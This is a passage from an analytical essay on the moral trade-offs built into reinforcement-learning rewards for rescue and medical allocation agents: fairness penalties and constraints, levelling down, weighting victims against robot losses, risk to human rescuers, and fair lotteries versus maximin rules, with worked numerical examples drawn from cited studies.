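A penalty reduces an agent's reward when it treats groups unequally, but the agent will still do so if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A constraint limits unequal treatment no matter how much reward the agent could gain by exceeding the limit.

In the repeated two-site example, let q be the share of trips to North. The gap between the two groups' chances of being reached is 1 − 2q. Suppose the reward is the expected number of survivors minus λ times the square of this gap. The reward is highest when 25% of trips go to North at λ = 0.05, and when 45% do at λ = 0.25. No finite weight achieves exactly 50%, because close to 50%, narrowing the gap further barely lowers the penalty but still reduces the expected number of survivors. Requiring at least 30% of trips to go to each site results in 30% going to North and 0.03 fewer expected survivors per emergency.

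Now suppose there are 20 people at South instead of two. Under the penalty with λ = 0.25, the rescuer stops going to North, because each trip there now saves 5.5 fewer lives on average than a trip to South. The constraint still requires 30% of trips to go to North, which means an average of 1.65 fewer lives saved per emergency. Someone who regards equal treatment as one value among several will prefer the penalty here, and someone who regards it as a right may prefer the constraint. A constraint can also be impossible to satisfy, for example if each group must receive at least 60% of trips, while a penalty always leaves the agent with a best option.

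Eaton and colleagues show how an agent can learn under such constraints. Their agent maximises total reward while keeping each group's expected reward at or above a minimum. A "regulator" algorithm puts extra weight on the reward of groups below the minimum, and a learner then finds the best policy for the new weights. The two repeat this until they approach a balance. The weights act as adjustable penalties, which the algorithm finds after the designer sets the minimum. Li and colleagues instead chose the weight themselves and then observed how much inequality remained.

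The algorithm produces a mixture of policies that satisfies the constraints on average, so a single policy from the mixture could still neglect a group. Eaton and colleagues describe a version that stops a surplus under one policy from offsetting a shortfall under another. They mention ventilators and disaster relief as possible uses but tested the algorithm on artificial networks.

### The levelling-down objection

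In the example with 140 ventilators, equal allocation rates led to ten more deaths in group A and saved nobody in group B. This is levelling down, which achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself must count even this as an improvement in one respect. Lang traces this objection to Parfit in *Levelling down revisited*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures in machine learning level down in practice, because they reduce gaps between groups regardless of how the gaps close.

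Under Li and colleagues' reward formula, leaving ventilators idle could even score higher than using them. Suppose 70 of 100 Black patients and 80 of 100 White patients have received ventilators. Ten more White patients arrive, and ten ventilators are free. Treating all ten raises the White rate to 82%, while refusing them all lowers it to 73%, much closer to the Black rate of 70%. If all ten could have survived, refusing them loses 20 points, but the smaller gap reduces the penalty by about 2.8 points a day. Without discounting or new arrivals, that reduction would make up for the loss in just over a week. The trained agent cannot leave ventilators idle, because a separate step in the program allocates every free one.

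White patients' allocation rate fell by 1.7 percentage points in Li and colleagues' study, but Black patients' rate rose by 7.5 points and more people survived overall, so the change was not levelling down.

A common reply to the objection is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can still be worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection still limits how much weight equality can have under one measure of inequality. For example, a reward might add up everyone's well-being and subtract w times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. If one patient is better off than 100 others who are all equal, making that patient worse off by 1 point narrows 100 gaps by 1 point each, which raises the reward whenever w is above 0.01. With 1,000 others, the limit would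 be 0.001, so a weight that doesn't favour levelling down in a small simulation can favour it in a large disaster.

Some egalitarians reply that inequality is objectionable only when it results from wrongdoing. They can condemn a biased severity score without thinking that anyone should lose a ventilator to even out the numbers between groups. A designer who agrees would correct the score and leave group shares out of the reward.

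Relational egalitarians object to hierarchy more than to unequal shares. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fair machine learning implicitly treats equality as a matter of distributing goods, and argues for a broader view. If a hospital repeatedly turns away members of one group, its members may reasonably conclude that the hospital regards them as inferior. Ending that insult could benefit them even if no more of them survive. This is a good reason to change a discriminatory rule, but a weak reason to let ten people die when ventilators are available.

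Designers can avoid levelling down by setting a minimum for every group, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends, or by maximising the reward of the group that gets least. Eaton and colleagues point out that the second method never leaves any group worse off than equal rewards would. If every group could get 10, the policy that is best for the lowest group gives it at least 10, and every other group gets at least as much. This guarantee covers only what the reward measures, so maximising the lowest allocation rate can still waste ventilators on people who cannot survive.

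*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for healthcare decisions that goes further by not allowing outcomes to get worse for those who do best. This rules out levelling down, but when supplies are fixed it can also rule out helping anyone else. Applied to allocation rates in the ventilator study, such a rule would have kept the White patients' rate from falling below 84.5% and blocked the change that helped Black patients.

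### Fairness in other emergency and health systems

Some systems aim to be fair but have no fairness term in their reward. *OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) describes an agent that chooses which of 184 facilities should respond to emergencies in Rivers State, Nigeria. Most of the facilities are in the south, around Port Harcourt, and the rural north has few. Tonwe calls the objective "equity-aware" because the agent loses points for any delay beyond the fastest possible response to each incident, wherever it happens.

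This penalty is zero for a city patient whose ambulance takes 5 minutes and for a villager whose ambulance takes 90, provided no other facility could respond sooner. Since the simulated incidents don't compete for vehicles, the agent sends help from the quickest facility. It did so in all 500 test incidents, while a rule that chose the geographically nearest facility did so in 63%. Minimising the average response time would lead to the same choices. The system also produces maps of places that no facility can reach in time, which could help a government decide where to build. Tonwe rejected formal constraints because they would need too much computing power and data for many poorer regions.

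Fairness can also mean deliberately giving one group priority. In *Online bipartite matching methodology for anti-epidemic resources allocation*, "group fairness" means that people at high risk get supplies first, so equal allocation rates would defeat its purpose. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), on repairs to electricity networks after disasters, distinguishes horizontal fairness, which improves service for poorly served areas, from vertical fairness, which favours more vulnerable communities. Horizontal fairness can require crews to repair lines in a different order, which may raise costs sharply. Vertical fairness sometimes adds little cost, because operators can direct scarce power to vulnerable people within areas that are already connected.

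*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) tests 12 policies for a simulated emergency department with two groups of patients. Triage takes 5 minutes on average for one group and 9 for the other. The paper checks whether the groups have equal average waits, 90th-percentile waits and longest waits. A policy can pass one check and fail another, because two groups may wait equally long on average while one has most of the very long delays.

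Fairness between groups and overall outcomes sometimes improve together. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, an agent helped US care teams decide which patients to contact and how. It reduced acute-care events by 12 percentage points compared with usual practice, and fairness measures across demographic groups also improved. As with the ventilators, the agent was compared with a policy that could be improved in both respects.

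## Trading victims against other goals: weights, priority orders and limits

A rescue robot can break down, drain its battery or spend an hour mapping empty rooms. Designers want it to avoid these things as well as help people, so most rescue rewards add up several goals:

R = w₁ × people − w₂ × damage − w₃ × energy + w₄ × area searched

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 2, the agent accepts less than five units of damage to help one more person and refuses more than five.

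Suppose the rescuer in the two-site example is a robot. The road to North is safe, but on the way back from South a wall has a 20% chance of falling and crushing the robot. Going to North saves 0.5 lives on average and going to South saves 0.6. If losing the robot counts as much as losing c lives, South scores 0.6 − 0.2c, so the robot goes there only if c is below 0.5. A designer who leaves robot damage out of the reward sets c to zero.

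### Exchange rates in published rewards

*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) tests a learning method on a search-and-rescue problem with a very high penalty for danger. The agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with 28 possible door positions along its edge. Four doors hide victims and eight hide hazards. The agent earns 10 points for opening a door onto a victim and loses 100 for opening one onto a hazard. It can also listen for noisy clues about how far away the victims and hazards are, which loses it 1 point each time. Moving carries no penalty.

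One hazard therefore cancels ten rescues, although there are only four people to rescue. An agent that saves all four but opens one door with a hazard behind it scores −60 at best, which is worse than the 0 it would score by never opening a door. Opening a door at random loses 27 points on average. A door is worth opening only if it is more than ten times as likely to hide a victim as a hazard.

This caution need not mean fewer rescues if information is easy to get. In one test, Fellows and colleagues' agent saved about as many victims as a version without memory, which hit roughly ten times as many hazards. The problem extends an older puzzle in which one door hides gold and another a tiger, so the penalty probably serves mainly to make listening worthwhile. As a moral judgement, the penalty would make sense if opening the wrong door could kill ten people, for example by letting a fire into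 a crowded stairwell, but it makes little sense as the price of a robot.

In the PA-SaR reward of Dimša and colleagues, finding one of the first five victims earns 10 points, as much as exploring another fifth of the floor. Those points would also offset 100 collisions with walls or ten with victims. Collisions do no harm in the simulation, but a real robot would need a much larger penalty for hitting people.

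Lee and colleagues give the formula for their building-search reward without numbers, so one can state its exchange rates only as ratios. The robot earns R₀ for each victim found. At each step it loses k_v × v² for driving at speed v, and it gains k_p × v if it is heading straight for its next target. If it covers a distance d in T steps at constant speed, these two terms add up to

k_p × d − k_v × d² / T

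The bonus depends only on the distance, but the penalty doubles if the robot makes the trip in half the time. Leaving the bonus aside, the reward for one victim offsets the penalty for R₀ / (k_v × v²) steps of driving. The penalty for facing directly away from the target is 2k_h per step, so R₀ / (2k_h) such steps cancel the reward for one victim. Lee and colleagues compare planners by total reward, which a planner can raise by driving more smoothly without finding more victims.

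### What a robot is worth

Unlike a victim, a robot has no claim of its own to survive. Its loss matters because of what it costs to replace and because it can no longer help people. Dimša and colleagues provide data from which a designer could estimate the second part. They ran simulated rescues of ten people who could move on their own, with teams of zero to eight robots, and fitted a curve to the results:

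people rescued = 1.899 + 0.440n − 0.031n²

Here n is the number of robots. The first two robots add 0.76 rescues per mission, the next two add 0.51, the next two 0.26 and the last two 0.01. On this curve, a team of two that loses one robot rescues 0.35 fewer people per mission, while a team of eight that loses one rescues no fewer. If a replacement takes ten missions to arrive, a robot is worth about 3.5 rescues to the small team and none to the large one.

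A fixed penalty per robot cannot match both figures. The designer would have to vary the penalty with the number of robots left, or simulate the later missions and count the people rescued in them. These figures come from one kind of simulated building, but the method would work with better data.

### Hazard penalties that stop the search

A large penalty for danger can make an agent do nothing. An early version of the PA-SaR reward penalised the robot directly for exposure to fire and dangerous ground, and the trained robots stayed inactive. Dimša and colleagues then removed these penalties. A second version gave points for each newly visited square and a penalty for running out of time, but the penalty was the same whether the robot had searched most of the building or hardly moved. The final reward gives credit for all the ground a robot has seen.

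The final reward has no term for fire, so the robot's exposure to fire has zero weight against a victim. Leaving fire out solved a training problem, but it also means the robot has no direct incentive to avoid a burning corridor.

### Policies that no other policy beats

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards for different goals separate. Abdelfattah and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In one, the user chooses weights before training and the agent learns a single policy. In the other, an algorithm finds a set of good policies and the user chooses among them once the consequences of each are visible.

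The second approach begins by discarding policies that nobody should want. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose ten people are trapped in a burning tower and a team of ten robots has four possible plans:

| Plan | People saved | Robots that return |
|---|---|---|
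| Stay outside | 0 | 10 |
| Search the lower floors | 4 | 5 |
| Search the lower floors by a slower route | 3 | 5 |
| Search every floor | 10 | 0 |

The slower route can be eliminated because the faster one saves one more person for the same number of robots. None of the three remaining plans dominates another, so choosing between them requires a judgement about what people and robots are worth.

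A weighted sum can never select the plan to search only the lower floors. If people have a weight of w and robots a weight of 1 − w, staying outside scores 10 − 10w, searching every floor scores 10w, and searching the lower floors scores 5 − w. At w = 0.5, the scores are 5, 5 and 4.5. Below 0.5 the best plan is to stay outside, and above 0.5 it is to search every floor. A small change in the weight around 0.5 therefore switches the team from saving nobody to sacrificing every robot. On a graph of people against robots, the lower-floors plan lies inside the straight line joining the other two, and a weighted sum can select only plans on the outer edge.

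This limits algorithms that search for policies by varying the weights. Optimistic Linear Support, one of the methods Abdelfattah and colleagues use for comparison, starts with two extreme settings, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and learns the best policy for each. It then tries weights in between and stops when new weights no longer yield a large enough improvement. In the tower example, it would find two plans and miss the third.

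A nonlinear formula can find the compromise plan. The Chebyshev method measures how far each plan falls short of the best possible result on each goal and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for staying outside, 10 for searching every floor and 6 for searching the lower floors, so the team searches the lower floors.

Tossing a coin between staying outside and searching every floor saves five people and five robots on average, which beats the lower-floors plan. Using a weighted sum that never selects the lower-floors plan therefore loses nothing if only averages over many fires matter. But someone facing a single fire may prefer that plan, because it saves four people for certain and the coin toss could save nobody.

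A weighted sum encodes the moral view that enough of any good can make up for the loss of any other. Utilitarians accept this structure if the weights reflect effects on well-being, so that a robot or a battery counts only for what it does for people. A designer who gives robots a weight for other reasons, such as a budget, departs from utilitarianism even if the formula looks the same.

### Strict priority orders

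Many people would say that saving a life always matters more than saving a machine. A strict (lexicographic) priority order expresses this view by considering robot losses only to break ties between plans that save equally many people. In the tower, the team then searches every floor, however many robots it loses.

The supervisor program that assigns tasks to PA-SaR's robot teams comes close to such an order. It gives a rescue task a base value of 10,000 and an exploration task a value of 100, then subtracts points for distance and crowding. For a team of four on a 50-by-50 map, these deductions come to less than 1,600 points, so a robot that can rescue always takes a reachable rescue task first. But this priority applies only to tasks on the supervisor's list. In the experiment where supervised teams rescued fewer people than unsupervised ones, a victim went on the list only after the team's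 single rescue robot had seen them, even if one of the other three robots had seen them earlier.

Under a strict priority order, an agent accepts any loss in a lower goal for the smallest gain in a higher one. Suppose one plan saves 0.500 lives on average and brings back all 50 robots, while another saves 0.501 lives and destroys all 50. The agent chooses the second plan. With a weighted sum, it would do so only if a life counted for more than 50,000 robots. If each robot would have saved another 0.1 lives on later missions, the second plan saves 0.001 more lives now but loses five later, on average.

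Defenders of the priority order can reply that the top goal should include lives saved later. This answers the case of the 50 robots, but it weakens the order, because money and energy can save lives elsewhere. The more of these effects the designer includes, the closer the reward function comes to trading all the goals against each other, with lives as the common unit.

Uncertainty causes a further difficulty because two plans rarely save exactly the same number of lives on average, so lower-priority goals would almost never count. A learning agent's estimates also usually contain errors far larger than 0.001. The designer could treat differences below 0.01 as ties, but then the ranking can become circular. Suppose plans A, B and C save 0.500, 0.508 and 0.516 lives on average and bring back 30, 20 and 10 robots. A ties with B on lives and beats it on robots, and B beats C for the same reason.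 But C beats A because it saves 0.016 more lives.

No single reward function can reproduce a strict priority order when outcomes are uncertain, because any finite weight on lives fails once the chance of a rescue is small enough. The weight of 501 failed in this way against sprained ankles. The supervisor's 10,000 points are enough only because each task there either is a rescue or is not.

### Thresholds and limits

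A threshold lets a lower goal count once the agent has done enough for a higher one. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced in 1998, the agent treats all results above a set level of the first goal as equally good and then compares them on the second goal. With a threshold of four people saved, the tower team searches the lower floors and brings back five robots. It leaves behind six people it could have saved, because saving more than four adds nothing.

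This makes a threshold on lives saved hard to defend. Thresholds fit duties that an agent can fulfil completely, such as not running into a victim or keeping an escape route open. Once the agent has met such a duty, it can save as many people as possible. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe a related method that maximises one goal and turns all the others into constraints. If the tower team may lose no more than five robots, it again chooses to search the lower floors, this time because that plan saves the most people within the limit. Limits on unequal treatment of groups have the same form.

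Dimša and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such a limit by adding a safety shield to their trained search robot. The shield checks each move the learned policy proposes. If the move, or a slip of one square from its destination, could put the robot on a victim or in a known fire, a cautious planner chooses another move. The shield also rejects ground that looks too dangerous.

| | Without shield | With shield |
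|---|---|---|
| Collisions with walls or victims per run | 117.7 | 0 |
| Victims found | 77% | 71% |
| Runs in which the robot found everyone | 43% | 30% |
| Floor explored | 69% | 64% |

Under the reward's weights, the shield's gains and losses were roughly equal. Finding 0.36 fewer of the six victims lowers the score by 3.6 points, less frequent bonuses for finding everyone lower it by 6.5, and the smaller area lowers it by 2.5, a total of 12.6. Avoiding the collisions raises it by at least 11.8 points. Someone who thinks a robot must not hit injured people would want the shield even if it made the score far worse.

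How strict a limit is matters as much as having one. In another experiment, Dimša and colleagues compared three conventional planners on 500 maps with unstable ground, where a robot can slip into a neighbouring square. Each robot had 300 steps to find 12 victims.

| Planner | Found everyone | Found everyone without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores slips | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Guards against a slip on every square | 35.0% | 34.4% |
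| Guards against slips only where it thinks one is possible | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The second planner does not enter narrow passages even on firm ground, so it often fails to finish. The third can approach a doubtful passage, look again and go through once it is confident enough. But it depends on good sensors, and in a separate test with very noisy measurements of the ground, it hit something in 3.6% of runs. A moral prohibition raises the same problem, because a robot that must avoid every move that could conceivably hurt someone can hardly move. A workable duty therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable.

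### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Designers who distrust their own intuitions can ask others to set the weights. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez, 2024) uses the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements about pairs of goals into weights. For each pair, someone states how many times as important one goal is as the other, usually from 1 to 9. A calculation finds the weights that best fit the answers. For example, if time and energy are equally important, and each is five times as important as either of two other goals, time and energy each get a weight of 5/12 and the other two goals each get 1/12.

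These are the weights that Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez give a food-delivery drone while it is far from both obstacles and the survivor. The weights change as the drone gets closer to either:

| Goal | Far from both | Near survivor only | Near obstacle only | Near both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.417 | 0.136 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| Energy | 0.417 | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.083 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.724 | 0.417 |
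| Human preference | 0.083 | 0.631 | 0.035 | 0.417 |

"Human preference" means the survivor's comfort with the drone's distance and speed. Near the survivor, it is weighted more than four times as heavily as time. This is reasonable for a food delivery, since frightened people may run away, but someone who is bleeding heavily would probably want the drone to hurry.

Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez based the method's comparisons on earlier research and their own online survey of 150 people. The method can also draw on expert judgement, but they report no panel of experts. They asked survey participants whether various drone designs seemed masculine or feminine, how far they would trust the drones in different jobs, how close they would let them come, and whether they would run from a drone moving at 5, 20 or 50 kilometres an hour. They describe no questions about whom a drone should help first,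 how long a victim could wait or how many people would justify losing a drone. The simulation has only one survivor, so it never involves choosing between victims.

Equal weights also don't make two goals equally important unless their rewards use comparable scales. The published energy reward is the remaining charge divided by the charge used, which is 9 when the battery is 90% full and 1 when it is half full. If a step lasts one second, the time penalty is 1. With equal weights, a drone with a nearly full battery would then gain more by flying around than by finishing. But the trained drones reached the survivor in most tests, so the program probably used something more than the published formula.

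Experts could compare victims' claims with other goals if asked, but a scale that stops at 9 would suit this poorly because it cannot directly express that a life matters a thousand times as much as a robot. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe an alternative by Akrour and colleagues, in which experts rank complete runs and an algorithm infers their preferences. An expert can judge whether a run that saves three people and wrecks two robots is better than one that saves two people and wrecks none, without putting a number on the trade-off.

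### Risk to human rescuers

Dimša and colleagues mention the danger to rescue workers as a reason to use robots, but none of the rewards discussed here has a term for that danger. An agent that assigns tasks to people as well as machines would need such a term.

Suppose a human rescuer could go to South in the two-site example and save 0.6 lives on average. If the reward counts every life equally, the trip is worthwhile whenever the rescuer's risk of death is below 60%. If the rescuer would save five more people later in their career, their death means six lives lost and the limit falls to 10%. A utilitarian could accept either calculation, depending on the facts, and would also count the danger to colleagues who go in after a rescuer in trouble.

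Most people would object to ordering someone to accept a 50% risk of death, even if the order would be expected to save more lives. Rescuers can appeal to the permission to favour oneself, which Parfit accepted. Firefighters gave up part of this permission by taking the job, since they agreed to face some danger for strangers, but they did not agree to unlimited danger. Above some level of risk, a service may therefore ask for volunteers but not give orders. A weighted sum cannot express this, because it ranks one option above the other, whereas the rescuer may either go or stay. The agent would need a limit on the risk of the tasks it assigns and a way to offer riskier tasks to volunteers.

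Replacing people with robots can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a robot would save 0.4 lives on average at South, while a human would save 0.6 but face a 5% risk of dying. Sending the human saves 0.15 more lives on balance, so choosing the robot means giving the rescuer's life more than four times the weight of a victim's. A service might defend that choice by saying that it is responsible for the dangers it sends its staff into, but not for the earthquake. A utilitarian would reject that distinction and send the human.

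A limit on the risk per mission does not cap the total risk to a rescuer who goes on many missions. With a 1% risk of death each time, the chance of dying within 100 missions is 63%. To avoid sending the same few skilled rescuers every time, the agent would have to track in its state how much risk each rescuer has already taken.

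## Lotteries and priority to the worst off

If the two-site emergency happened a thousand times, an agent that maximises expected survivors would go to South every time and never reach anyone at North. A rescuer who tossed a coin would give the person at North a chance, but would save slightly fewer people on average. Some philosophers think fairness requires the coin toss, and some rules that give priority to the worst off also require it.

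### Why a reward maximiser never needs a coin

Going to North adds 0.5 expected lives and going to South adds 0.6, so choosing between them by coin toss adds the average, 0.55, which is less than going to South would add.

The same holds at every step of a longer task. An agent that knows the value of each action in its present state can take the one with the highest value. If several actions tie, it can settle on one of them and lose nothing. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) state the general theorem in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. If a process has a single reward that adds up over time, at least one of the best policies uses no randomness and depends only on the present state.

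The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. If a robot has no memory and cannot tell two junctions apart in thick smoke, it might circle forever by always turning left, so turning at random can help. Many agents also act at random during training to learn what their actions do. In both cases the purpose of the randomness is to increase the total reward, not to treat the victims fairly.

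### Diamond's objection and Broome's claims

The economist Peter Diamond objected to this indifference to lotteries in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem. He rejected the theorem's assumption that society ranks risky prospects by expected utility (Segal lists the theorem's assumptions in *Randomization and Fairness*).

Expected utility requires an axiom called independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, since the chocolate is the same in both. Suppose Ana and Ben each need the only dose of a drug, and giving it to either is equally good. A coin with Ana on both sides gives her the dose for certain. By independence, replacing Ana with Ben on one side makes the toss no better or worse, so a fair toss between them is exactly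 as good as giving the dose to Ana outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. "Ben dies after losing a fair draw" may be a better outcome than "Ben dies because the doctor picked Ana", and independence then no longer forces a tie. A reward designer can apply this idea by adding an action that draws lots at fixed odds and giving the agent a bonus for using it. In the two-site example, an even draw beats going to South if the bonus is worth more than 0.05 lives. The agent would choose to draw lots every time, so its policy would still be deterministic. The designer would have to limit the bonus to once per emergency so that the agent couldn't accumulate reward by drawing lots repeatedly.

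The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, a lottery is fair because it gives each claimant a chance of getting it, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that these chances should match the relative strengths of the claims. If a claim is as strong as the gain in survival chance that help would bring, the person at North has a claim of 0.5 and each person at South has a claim of 0.3. The rescuer should then go to North with probability 5/8, so that the chances of a visit are also in the ratio 5 to 3.

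Broome holds that fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that it would therefore be perfectly fair to withhold a good from everyone with an equal claim to it. Broome would still save somebody because the outcome is better, and he thinks this reason can outweigh fairness. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, thinks fairness itself requires the largest equal chances available, so a procedure that gave everyone a 10% chance when 50% was possible would be unfair.

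Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the weights Broome's lotteries need are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin thinks the objection fails. A rescue agent can easily calculate the weights once someone has decided what makes a claim strong, but survival gain is only one possible criterion. A patient already in treatment may have a stronger claim than their survival gain alone would give them.

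### When maximin requires a lottery

An ex ante maximin rule makes the lowest survival chance as high as possible. Let p be the probability that the rescuer goes to North. The survival chances are then

North: 0.2 + 0.5p

South: 0.9 − 0.3p for each person

If the rescuer always goes to North, these are 0.7 and 0.6, so the lowest is 0.6. If the rescuer always goes to South, the lowest is 0.2. As p rises, the chance at North rises and the chances at South fall, so the lowest chance peaks where the two lines cross:

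0.2 + 0.5p = 0.9 − 0.3p

0.8p = 0.7

p = 7/8

All three people then have a survival chance of 0.6375, which no policy without a lottery can guarantee them. The lottery saves 1.91 people on average, slightly more than always going to North (1.90) but fewer than always going to South (2.00).

Milder rules can require a lottery too. The α-fairness functions used earlier to compare groups also work for individuals. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, uses this family of functions, which runs from the plain sum at α = 0, through the product at α = 1, to maximin as α grows without limit. The table shows the best odds under four members of the family, given the survival chances.

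| Rule | α | Chance of going to North | Lowest survival chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.5 | 60% | 0.50 | 1.94 |
| Product | 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| Maximin | unlimited | 87.5% | 0.64 | 1.91 |

If the rescuer has to pick one site, the product of the three chances is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252 for North and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 for South, so the product rule favours North. A lottery at the odds in the table raises the product to 0.262. The square-root rule also favours North over South, and under that rule too a lottery scores higher than either site. In this example, a lottery is the best option for every α above about 0.12.

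*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains agents with the generalised Gini function, which is less gradual. The function sorts people from worst off to best off, multiplies their levels by weights that decrease along the list and add up to 1, and sums the results. With three people, the weight on the worst off must be more than a third. The best policy is the maximin lottery if that weight is above 0.375, and going to South every time if it is below.

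Maximin can give up far more expected lives than it gains when someone is almost beyond help. In the earlier example of a third site, help would raise one person's survival chance only from 0.01 to 0.02. That person has the lowest chance whatever the rescuer does, so under maximin the rescuer always goes there, giving up 0.6 expected lives at South to gain 0.01. The product rule avoids this mistake because help doubles that person's chance but multiplies the chance at North by 3.5. With slightly different numbers, however, it leads to the same mistake, since raising someone's chance from 0.001 to 0.004 would count for more than raising the chance at North from 0.2 to 0.7. If one person is certain to die whatever the rescuer does, the product is zero for every policy and the rule cannot rank the policies.

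### Fair chances or fair outcomes

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a designer can make each person's survival a separate reward, G₁, G₂ and so on, and combine the rewards with a fairness function f. The function can come after the averaging over chance or before it:

f(E[G₁], E[G₂], …) or E[f(G₁, G₂, …)]

Researchers call the ex ante view the scalarised expected return and the ex post view the expected scalarised return.

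Maximin leads to different choices depending on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over outcomes. Maximizing the lowest expected return leads to the lottery with p = 7/8. If the minimum is taken within each outcome first, it is 1 if all three people live and 0 if anyone dies, so its expected value is the probability that everyone survives. If the deaths are independent once the rescuer has chosen a site, this probability is 0.252 for North and 0.162 for South. A lottery gives a probability between these two, so the rescuer always goes to North.

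The literature disagrees about which order is right. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the first can guarantee fair treatment, though it notes that this order cannot be split into a reward for each step. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends the second for problems like choosing a patient's treatment, because patients care about their own outcome rather than the average over many patients.

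That last point is a problem for the first order when the average is taken over separate emergencies. A rescuer who followed a fixed rota, going to North in seven of every eight emergencies, would produce the same averages as the lottery. But the person trapped at North in the eighth emergency would have no chance of a visit and would gain nothing from visits to other people. To be fair to individuals ex ante, the rescuer has to choose by lottery within each emergency.

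Fair chances can also lead to unfair outcomes that were avoidable. Saunders discusses an example from Iwao Hirose in which two hungry people could share two loaves. Tossing one coin for both loaves gives each person one loaf on average, as sharing does, but leaves one of them hungry. Hirose concludes that fairness is about distributing goods, not chances. Saunders replies that among procedures that treat people equally, we should prefer those with fair outcomes, and that chances matter when the good cannot be divided.

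Suppose a drone can take water to one of two villages each day for two days. If it chooses by coin toss each day, there is a 50% chance that one village gets nothing. If it records where it went on the first day, it can always supply both. A fairness function applied to expected returns scores these two policies equally, whereas one applied to outcomes scores the second higher. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the function to outcomes, which is harder to compute, and trains policies that can change during a run, because fixed policies may be far from optimal.

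### Lotteries between groups of different sizes

Taurek would toss a coin between groups of any size. A proportional lottery gives each group a chance in proportion to its numbers. In Jens Timmermann's version (2004), each person holds one ticket, and the rescuer goes to the winner's site and saves everyone there. If Nora is at one site and Sam and Tess are at the other, Nora has a one-third chance of being rescued.

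Scanlon objects that a coin toss makes Tess's presence irrelevant. Saunders argues that saving the larger number is open to the same objection. If three people are at one site and one is at the other, adding a second person to the smaller site changes nothing, because the rescuer still goes to the three. Under a proportional lottery, the second person raises the smaller group's chance of rescue from 25% to 40%.

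Hirose raises a subtler objection, a dilemma about whether people at the same site may pool their chances. If they may not, each site gets a one-third chance and the rescuer saves nobody the rest of the time. Avoiding that outcome leads back to a coin toss. If they may, one could just as well draw lots for who is *not* to be saved. Drawing either Sam or Tess would then mean that neither is saved, which gives Nora a two-thirds chance.

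Saunders answers with a two-stage lottery. The rescuer first draws one person not to be saved. If it is Nora, no conflict remains, and the rescuer saves Sam and Tess. If it is Sam, the rescuer tosses a coin between Nora and Tess. If Tess wins, the rescuer goes to her site and saves Sam there as well, because leaving him would help nobody. If Tess is drawn first, the same procedure applies with Sam and Tess swapped. Nora's chance of being saved is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as in the proportional lottery.

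Saunders does not claim that the method always gives proportional odds, but it does if the rescuer keeps drawing names until everyone left is at one site. This is because the last name would belong to someone at that site, and each person is equally likely to be last. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, objects that even the most plausible version of the weighted lottery fails to show each person equal moral respect.

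### Do lotteries waste lives?

With Nora, Sam and Tess, going to the larger group saves two people, while a proportional lottery saves an average of 1.67 and a coin toss an average of 1.5. Hirose points out that in an extreme case a lottery might result in one person being saved while a million die. Saunders replies that the purpose of a lottery is to give the smaller group a chance, and that someone who finds the possible loss of life too great can say that the greater good overrides fairness in that case.

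The number of lives lost by holding a lottery, rather than always saving the larger group, depends heavily on the kind of lottery. Between one person and a group of N, a coin toss loses (N − 1) / 2 lives on average. A proportional lottery loses only (N − 1) / (N + 1), which is less than one life however large the group, because saving the one person becomes less likely as the group grows. Proportional lotteries lose the most lives when both groups are large. Between 400 people and 600, the average loss is 0.4 × 200 = 80 lives. A lottery that ignores medical prospects can also give help to people who will die anyway, and in the ventilator study of Li and colleagues, survival was about ten percentage points lower under such a lottery than under the trained agent.

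Scanlon saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. Saunders reads this as assuming that luck has already decided who is in which group, as in Taurek's coastguard example. If five people are shipwrecked and luck puts four of them in a lifeboat and one in the water, a policy of saving the larger group gives each person an 80% chance of rescue before the groups form. A proportional lottery gives each person only a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance.

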